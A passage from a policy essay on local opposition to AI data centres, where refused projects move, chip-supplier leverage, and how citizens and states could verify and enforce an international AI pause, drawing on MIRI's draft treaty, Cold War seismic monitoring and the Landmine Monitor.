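Much of the value comes from projects that were delayed rather than blocked. In the original estimate, only 28 per cent of the value was blocked outright, and the same share of the $130 billion for early 2026 would be about $37 billion. Axios reported that another research firm, Sightline Climate, had only nine cancelled projects in its database by February 2026. Cancellations have become more common since then. Relae counted 16 in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped four more through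 zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) puts the total since 2024 at $271 million, which cannot be right if one quarter came to $64 billion, and is probably meant to be $271 billion.

Opposition is also only one cause of delay. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Sightline expected 30 to 50 per cent of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 to open late or not at all. Sightline blamed shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local communities. When a project lacks electricity and also faces local opposition, its delay will look like the opponents' success even if the lack of electricity caused it.

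### Compared with what developers are building

Cleanview, which checks satellite images for foundations and steel, found that developers started building 8.4 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity in the third quarter of 2026. That was 28 per cent less than in the record spring quarter, but 55 per cent more than a year earlier. October was the second-busiest month on record, with 4.6 gigawatts. Three very large buildings accounted for more than a third of that, including one for Anthropic and one for Oracle and OpenAI. If developers had started those three a month earlier, the third-quarter fall would have been 14 per cent.

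In all, 58 gigawatts of data centre capacity were under construction, nearly as much as the 65 already operating. Cleanview estimates that the data centres started in 2026 will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip, or roughly $300 billion per quarter. If Relae values projects the same way, opponents got about $1 of projects cancelled for every $5 that developers started. If Relae leaves out the chips, the cancelled share is larger.

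Developers have also kept proposing new sites. Construction Dive (2026) reports that the number of planned American projects tripled between March and August 2026. Companies announce far more projects than they build, so some of the added projects will never be built, whether or not people protest against them.

Local opponents have had a much bigger physical effect than the pause campaigns have. They have made data centres slower and more expensive to build, without persuading anybody that AI might cause human extinction. But American data centre capacity is still growing quickly.

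### Pauses from New York to Thailand

Many local governments now act against data centres before anyone applies to build one. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes an 18-month moratorium in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and another in Independence County, Arkansas, that runs through 2031, although no developer had proposed a data centre there.

States followed with their own measures. Maine's legislature voted to stop data centres of more than 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April 2026, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026). New York then became the first state to impose a pause, when Governor Kathy Hochul halted the construction of very large data centres by executive order (Pluribus News, *N.Y. data center freeze adds to growing state backlash*, 2026). Texas stopped connecting new data centres to its grid until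 an audit was complete, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

After the midterms, nine states had a governor or governor-elect who had imposed or promised a pause on data-centre construction. Cleanview calculates that these states hold 41 per cent of planned American capacity. Most of the pledges would spare projects already under construction, so their effect will take time to appear, and some governors may drop them once they see the tax revenue.

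A national pause is much less likely. In March 2026 Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction and upgrading of data centres above a certain power demand (Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026)). It would face the same presidential veto as the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence.

Abroad, Thailand and the Canadian city of Hamilton have temporarily stopped data centre construction, according to Luccioni and LaCroix. The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun* also reports opposition in Chile, India, the suburbs of Tokyo, Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia.

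Most of these campaigns seem to have arisen separately. The clearest organised link is Stop Dirty Data Centres, whose two days of protest in November involved more than 100 groups in Europe. American groups also copy one another, as Peculiar did, and in July they held 142 protests in 42 states over one weekend. But there is little evidence that the American and European campaigns plan together, and none that either has a partner in China. Donald Trump has called the American opposition a "China PR thing", but experts told PolitiFact that this was exaggerated.

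The number of American groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026). Data Center Watch's next count was 843. Growth may have stalled, or researchers may have already found most of the groups.

### Where refused projects go

The published totals do not show what happened to projects after developers gave up a site, so the evidence of leakage comes from individual cases. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the land for a data centre called Project Blue. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needed much less water. In June 2026 Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, but the moratorium does not apply there because Hermantown is in Minnesota.

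Developers can also move refused projects to another country. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and did not resume until 2022. Developers built heavily in nearby Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia. Both places now have their own opponents of data centres, so protest can spread when projects move.

If the nine American states stopped every planned project and none of the projects moved, new construction would fall by 41 per cent. But construction in other states would continue to grow, and Cleanview's figures show annual starts doubling in a year. At that rate, the country would return to its old pace of building after log₂(1/(1 − x)) years, where x is the share of construction that the bans removed, excluding projects that moved to other states.

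| Share of refused capacity that moves to other states | Net fall in US construction | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 9 months |
| Half | 21% | 4 months |
| Nine-tenths | 4% | 3 weeks |

In this example the delay stays the same however long the bans last, because the states without bans keep doubling their construction every year. Opponents would have to remove half of all new capacity, after leakage, to cause a one-year delay, and seven-eighths to cause a three-year delay. Construction will not double every year forever, and if it slows for other reasons, a ban will cause a longer delay.

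Frontier training might slow by less than construction as a whole, because it needs only part of the capacity. If four companies each wanted two gigawatts for training, their eight gigawatts would be 14 per cent of what is under construction in the United States. In principle, they could get all of it even if opponents stopped the other 86 per cent, but they would have to outbid every other customer and would have less capacity left to run the products that bring in revenue. Training would therefore probably slow well before opponents had stopped that much construction.

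Training is also unusually easy to move, because it has no users waiting for answers, as a chatbot does, who would notice the delay from a distant site. Companies can also use smaller sites. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking harder for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects face delays. Replacing one gigawatt would take about 40 of these. Scattered sites are awkward for training, but companies could move their chatbots there and keep the big sites for training.

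Opponents would therefore need to stop most new capacity in the United States and in every other country with spare electricity and access to the chips. One willing host could undo much of their work, however many others blocked construction. Abu Dhabi has planned a five-gigawatt campus for American AI companies since 2025, and its residents cannot vote out the planners. China's government can likewise override local objections to a site it considers important. American export policy is the main limit on data centres moving to such places, since the US government has a large say in which countries may buy the best chips.

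A slowdown in the United States could still make investors less willing to fund frontier companies. Investors have bet heavily on continued growth, and Cleanview warns that a lasting slowdown would affect the stock market. If funding fell as a result, a few hundred town councils would have achieved something that the boycotts did not. There is no sign of this in October's figures.

### Bills, water and noise

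Most people who oppose data centres do so for reasons other than stopping superintelligence. Koyama and colleagues used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centres, with 102,328 comments, and then grouped the arguments against the centres. The use of scarce resources such as power and water accounted for 42.8 per cent of the arguments, and secretive or disputed planning for another 34.2 per cent. The rest were mostly general political opposition and complaints about unaccountable companies, and none of the groups was about extinction.

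Reddit users are not typical residents, and the method probably overstates hostility because it counted posts reporting a data centre's rejection as opposition. But a Pew Research Center survey also found concern about data centres. In that survey, 39 per cent of Americans thought they were bad for the environment, and 38 per cent thought they raised household energy costs.

Developers can do something about these complaints. Virginia now makes large data centre companies pay for the power lines built only for them. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy claims Meta's payments for electricity will save other customers $20 billion over 20 years. UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed* quotes a resident who says developers offered households $10,000 each to support a project that officials had rejected. Some residents thought this was too little, which suggests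 a larger offer might have persuaded them.

Concessions don't always win over opponents. Companies that build their own power stations take less from the grid, but they often burn gas, and the fumes give neighbours a new reason to object. People who are angry about secret negotiations may not want money. Still, a quiet data centre that uses little water and lowers local electricity bills would satisfy many of today's opponents, even though it would train a frontier model just as well as a noisy one.

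A pause campaigner who works with these groups should therefore expect to lose many of them when the developer improves its offer. She could ask for something the developer can't as easily concede, such as a rule requiring a site's operator to disclose large training runs. But a town council may have no legal power to demand this, and a judge might overturn a planning decision made for reasons unrelated to land use.

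### Could citizens reach the chipmakers?

Far fewer factories can make advanced AI chips than there are sites that could host a data centre. ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the world's leading AI chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make much of the fast memory those chips need, and Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and equipment. If any of these suppliers stopped, frontier developers could not replace it within a year or two.

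The Dutch government can block such exports. Under American pressure, it has never allowed ASML to sell an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Dutch citizens have also partly stopped an export. In February 2024, after Oxfam Novib and two other groups sued, an appeal court in The Hague ordered the government to stop sending parts for F-35 fighter aircraft to Israel. Parts could still go to the United States, where manufacturers could put them into aircraft for Israel. In October 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the decision belonged to the government, but told it to reassess the export licence.

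A similar lawsuit over chipmaking machines would be harder to win. The F-35 case relied on rules that forbid arms exports where there is a clear risk of serious violations of the laws of war. No comparable rule covers machines that might help somebody build superintelligence. The same machines also make chips for phones, cars and hospitals, so banning their export would do a lot of unrelated damage.

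Protests by local people against losing their land led TSMC to drop a proposed factory site in Longtan, Taiwan, in 2023. The company looked for other sites in Taiwan and kept expanding, so this was another case of leakage. The protesters wanted to keep their homes and did not oppose advanced chips.

Workers might have more power than neighbours, because leaving a chip factory idle is extremely expensive. But when thousands of Samsung employees went on strike in July 2024, they wanted better pay, and the company said production was unaffected. Workers who went on strike against AI would be giving up wages to shrink their own industry.

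National interest is a bigger obstacle. Chips are among the most important exports of both Taiwan and South Korea, and many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for TSMC helps protect them from China. Both governments also rely on American military protection, and they would be very reluctant to cut off American AI companies because of a petition.

The pause movement is badly placed to change this. As of summer 2026, PauseAI had no chapters in Asia, where the main suppliers other than ASML are based. The Netherlands is the obvious place to try, because PauseAI began in Utrecht, less than 100 kilometres from ASML's headquarters. There is little sign so far of a campaign against chip suppliers over frontier AI.

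Even a successful campaign would work slowly. If ASML stopped delivering machines tomorrow, the factories that already have them would go on making chips, and developers would go on training models on the chips already in data centres. Refusing to make AI chips at TSMC would have an effect sooner, but developers could still use the chips they had.

A new restriction would also hurt American companies more than Chinese ones, because China already has no extreme ultraviolet machines and limited access to TSMC's best chips. It might narrow the American lead, and it would give Chinese factories even more reason to replace foreign suppliers. Campaigners could also ask the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling China older machines, which would affect China and the United States more equally but provoke both at once.

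The suppliers would be more useful if Washington and Beijing had already agreed to a pause. The suppliers' governments would then have much less to fear from cooperating, and the companies' sales records could help inspectors trace the chips.

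## Checking and enforcing a pause without the powers of a state

If a campaign won a promise to pause from the heads of the AI companies or from the US and Chinese governments, each party would want to know that the others were keeping it. Sales records could help inspectors trace AI chips, but a developer could still cheat by using known chips or finding a way to need fewer of them.

### What somebody would have to watch

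Inspectors would have to track the world's stock of AI chips, the large training runs that use them, and the research that makes smaller runs more powerful.

Chipmakers know how many chips they have made and who first bought them. They know less about where the chips went afterwards, because buyers can resell, rent out or smuggle them. Citizens see little more than the sales totals in company accounts.

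The company that operates a data centre can tell what its chips are doing. A cloud company can often guess what a customer is doing from the network traffic, since training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. People outside the building usually can't see the chips' activity or the traffic.

Research is the hardest to see, because a better training method may begin as an idea that a few colleagues share. It also matters because better methods can reduce the computation that training requires. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft MIRI published in November 2025, cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, after three years a developer could reach the same level with one twenty-seventh of the computation,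 so a limit that once seemed safe might no longer be safe.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Private citizens have helped to check on a superpower before. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. Gorbachev's adviser Evgeny Velikhov signed for the academy. The NRDC had no experience in seismology, so it bought the equipment and recruited seismologists from American universities (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018, *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний*).

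The project needed permission from the Soviet government. Gorbachev wanted to show that he was serious about arms control, although his defence ministry and the ministry that built the bombs opposed monitoring agreements with the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), a leading Soviet scientist said the aim was to convince sceptics that a test ban could be verified. The authorities kept the Americans off the test site but let them choose places 200 to 300 kilometres away.

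The first instruments were in place by mid-July. The Soviet Union had halted its tests, so the stations recorded background ground vibrations and quarry blasts rather than nuclear explosions. The scientists later set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tonnes to calibrate the stations. They found that three stations at that distance could detect an explosion equivalent to about 10 tonnes of TNT, less than a thousandth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

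They also helped settle an old accusation by American officials that the Soviet Union was breaking a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. Seismic waves lose less strength in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, so a Soviet test there could look more than twice as large on a seismograph as an equal one in Nevada. In 1988 each government let the other measure a nuclear test at its test site. Scientists from both countries concluded that no Soviet test at Semipalatinsk had broken the limit.

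The American government was less accommodating. In November 1986 the State Department refused to let Soviet seismologists enter Nevada, so they had to choose the sites for their own stations there without seeing them.

The project took away a favourite argument of people who opposed a test ban, that nobody could check one, though it did not persuade Reagan to stop testing. In June 1990 the two governments signed a protocol that allowed on-site inspections and the use of three seismic stations in the testing country. The governments had other reasons to agree by then. Amramina and Pilipenko belong to the institute that ran the Soviet side, so they may overrate the project, but they admit that specialists already knew most of what it found. Its main value was to show the public and politicians what seismologists could do, which made it harder for officials to quote only the experts who suited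 them.

AI campaigners could copy this by inviting American and Chinese researchers to test monitoring equipment in a data centre in each country. They would need a willing host, as the NRDC did, and equipment that works at closer range, because a training run produces no seismic waves.

### Campaigners who report on governments

The landmine treaty created no permanent inspectorate, so in 1998 the campaigners who had won it founded the Landmine Monitor to check compliance. Its network of researchers reports on governments, including those that never joined the treaty.

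Every year, members of the treaty must declare their stocks of mines and their progress in clearing minefields. The Monitor's researchers compare these declarations with news reports, interviews and casualty records, ask officials about discrepancies, and publish the results annually. They cannot punish anyone, but a government that violates the treaty may have to explain itself to the other members. In 2013 Yemen admitted a 2011 violation, after journalists and campaigners had reported mines near the capital.

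The Monitor is much weaker at tracking mines in storage. Its researchers had no way to count China's stockpile themselves. They long estimated it at 110 million antipersonnel mines, until China told them in 2014 that it had fewer than five million. Researchers also struggle to work in war zones and police states, and the Monitor depends on governments for much of its money.

AI chips are like landmines in a warehouse, which are harder to detect than landmines in a field. A buried mine eventually injures somebody, and a doctor or neighbour can report it. A forbidden training run may hurt nobody until the developer uses the model, and by then the pause has already failed.

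### What citizens could see

Satellite images are citizens' best tool for finding large data centres. Cleanview already uses them to count new data centres in the United States, and they can also show cooling equipment and power lines. But a data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. Small sites are also easy to miss.

The table shows why small sites matter. MIRI's drafters calculate that 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would take about two years to perform 10^24 elementary calculations, the training limit in their draft. The other times follow from that figure. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. The last column gives the drafters' view of how hard each site would be to find.

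| Hidden chips | Power | Time to reach the limit | Could governments find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 2 years | Very difficult |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | 4 months | Difficult |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 hours | Yes |

A thousand hidden chips could therefore break the limit in under two weeks while using about as much electricity as 1,150 American homes. The limit is deliberately low, though, and the same chips would need more than three years to complete a training run of 10^26 calculations, the size at which the American FRONTIER Act would apply. But if training methods kept improving threefold a year, after three years the chips could match the result of such a run in about six weeks. Finding the big data centres would be enough for a while, but only if somebody also stopped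 research into better training methods.

Power records have similar limits. Planning files, grid applications and generator permits can show how large a site is and when it will open, but they rarely show what the chips are doing. Thousands of chips tend to speed up and slow down together during training, so detailed readings of electricity use might reveal a training run. The operator and the utility normally keep those readings private, and Chinese utilities are unlikely to share theirs with foreign campaigners.

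OpenAI's September pause was an accidental test of what outsiders can see. There is no sign that anyone outside the company noticed the restart in the three weeks before OpenAI announced it, even though it is one of the most closely watched companies in the world.

Whistleblowers can report what satellites cannot detect, such as the purpose of a training run or a new method. They are more likely to expose a large training run, which needs many staff, than a research breakthrough, which might need only a few. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. A secret shared by 500 people would almost certainly come out within a year, while one shared by ten would have a 90 per cent chance of staying secret.

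Fear of punishment also keeps people quiet. Campaigners can give a whistleblower a lawyer and a safe way to pass on documents, but they cannot stop a prosecution or give her family a visa. An engineer in Shenzhen would risk far more than one in San Francisco. If American staff talked and Chinese staff did not, citizens would catch more American cheating even if both countries cheated equally.

Leaked documents need no named witness, but a rival could forge them, and outsiders may struggle to prove they are real without exposing the leaker.

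Independent researchers can also test the models that companies release. A sudden jump in ability might show that a company had kept training, but it might also come from a better way of using an old model. Rendall and colleagues also warn that present measurements of ability are imprecise and often wrong. These tests would not detect a new model that a company kept to itself.

### What MIRI's draft would require

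MIRI proposes an agreement led by the United States and China, with other countries joining later. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, which is a tenth of the limit PauseAI proposed and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site before they began.

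Owners would have 120 days to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared, monitored site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, condenses the same fifteen articles and keeps their numerical limits. It also sketches a gradual path to those limits. The two governments would first jointly promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would negotiate binding limits only after that. The channel for AI incidents that they agreed to set up in September 2026 resembles part of this plan.

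The table sorts the main requirements by who could carry them out.

| Requirement | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Look for undeclared data centres | Citizens, for the largest sites |
| Collect whistleblowers' reports | Citizens |
| Put inspectors, cameras and meters in data centres | Companies, by consent |
| Obey the limits on training runs | Companies, by consent |
| Let outsiders test newly trained models | Companies, by consent |
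| Protect whistleblowers from prosecution and offer them asylum | States only |
| Gather all larger chip clusters into monitored sites | States only |
| Track every new chip and halt production that nobody can monitor | States only |
| Ban research into stronger general AI and better AI chips | States only |
| Inspect a suspicious site within 24 hours | States only |
| Refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement | States only |
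| Use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force | States only |

Citizens and willing companies could do five of these twelve things, which would make a promise easier to believe. None would stop a developer who refused to take part, and a company that did take part could withdraw its consent on the day it decided to cheat. MIRI's drafters reject voluntary chip registration for this reason, and because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

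The agreement's harshest terms apply to countries outside it. Members would normally refuse to sell these countries AI chips or the machines to make them. If such a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could attack the facilities involved. David Abecassis, one of the drafters, compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance between former rivals. No citizens' movement could act as such an alliance, and a group that tried to sabotage data centres would be committing crimes that PauseAI has promised to condemn.

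Even governments would have trouble inspecting each other under these rules. The agreement's executive council, at first only the United States and China, must approve every surprise inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own soil. The other would probably take a refusal as a sign of guilt, and it would still have spies and satellites. But citizens would then have to trust intelligence agencies that seldom show their evidence.

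### Who would watch the inspectors?

A government that knows where all the large chip clusters are, and what leading AI researchers are working on, could use that knowledge against its opponents. Under the draft, officials could interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Critics of a pause can reasonably object that this concentrates a great deal of power to prevent something that may never happen.

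MIRI's drafters accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present race is more dangerous because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. They suggest narrow powers, shared oversight and openness as safeguards.

Their comparison is convincing only to someone who thinks superintelligence is fairly likely to arrive soon. Anyone who doubts this would be accepting surveillance to prevent a tyranny they think unlikely. The argument is also hard to reconcile with MIRI's main warning. If nobody can control a superintelligence built with present methods, as its researchers believe, then owning one would not give ten people lasting power over everybody else. MIRI would do better to argue that surveillance is bad, but less bad than extinction.

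The safeguards could also fail to restrain the council's own members. If American forces bombed a data centre in a third country, the council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. But the council acts only by consensus, so the United States could block a finding against itself, and smaller countries would have no vote.

MIRI's earlier text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave more of the checking to a central international body than the newer one, which leaves most of it to the United States and China. This change partly addresses the worry about a single powerful authority, but it spreads power between two governments without giving ordinary people any more of it. Campaigners could help by reporting on the inspectors as the Landmine Monitor reports on armies, though they could do so far more freely in the United States than in China.

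### How a pause would end

PauseAI wants a pause to last until developers can guarantee safety, but someone would have to decide when they can. MIRI's draft leaves the details open but suggests several conditions, including a record over many years of solving alignment problems and broad agreement among experts that the methods work.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats the end of a pause as a series of steps, each raising the permitted amount of computation. None of the nuclear, biological and environmental treaties he surveyed sets conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse, so negotiators would have little to copy.

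The obvious ways to decide when a pause should end all have drawbacks. A fixed end date would be clear, but companies could spend the final months preparing to race and lobbying against an extension. A council of experts could judge the danger directly, but governments might disagree with its verdict or its choice of questions. An agreement with no conditions for ending the pause might continue long after the danger had passed. Whatever the test, AI companies would try to meet its wording, and people who wanted a permanent ban would try to keep the limits in place.

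Finke recommends a mixture in which the parties would agree to a fixed pause and set up a new organisation at the start, which would use that time to work out when development could safely resume. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances. The plan is sensible because nobody can write a good safety test today, but it postpones the hardest argument and gives both sides years to fight for control of the organisation.

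Finke and MIRI also disagree about how hard it should be to leave an agreement. Finke suggests four months' notice. Developers have built a frontier data centre in about that time, and members would need to be free to respond before an outsider caught up. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over its larger chip clusters and chipmaking machines or make them unusable. MIRI's terms would do more to prevent a race, but a government that feared being trapped might refuse to sign.

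If a pause rested only on company promises, each company could probably restart without notice as soon as it stopped believing its rivals, even if the cause was a false alarm. If volunteers watched 500 large data centres and wrongly reported 1 per cent of them each month, they would raise five false alarms a month, and any one could give a company that wanted to resume training a respectable excuse.
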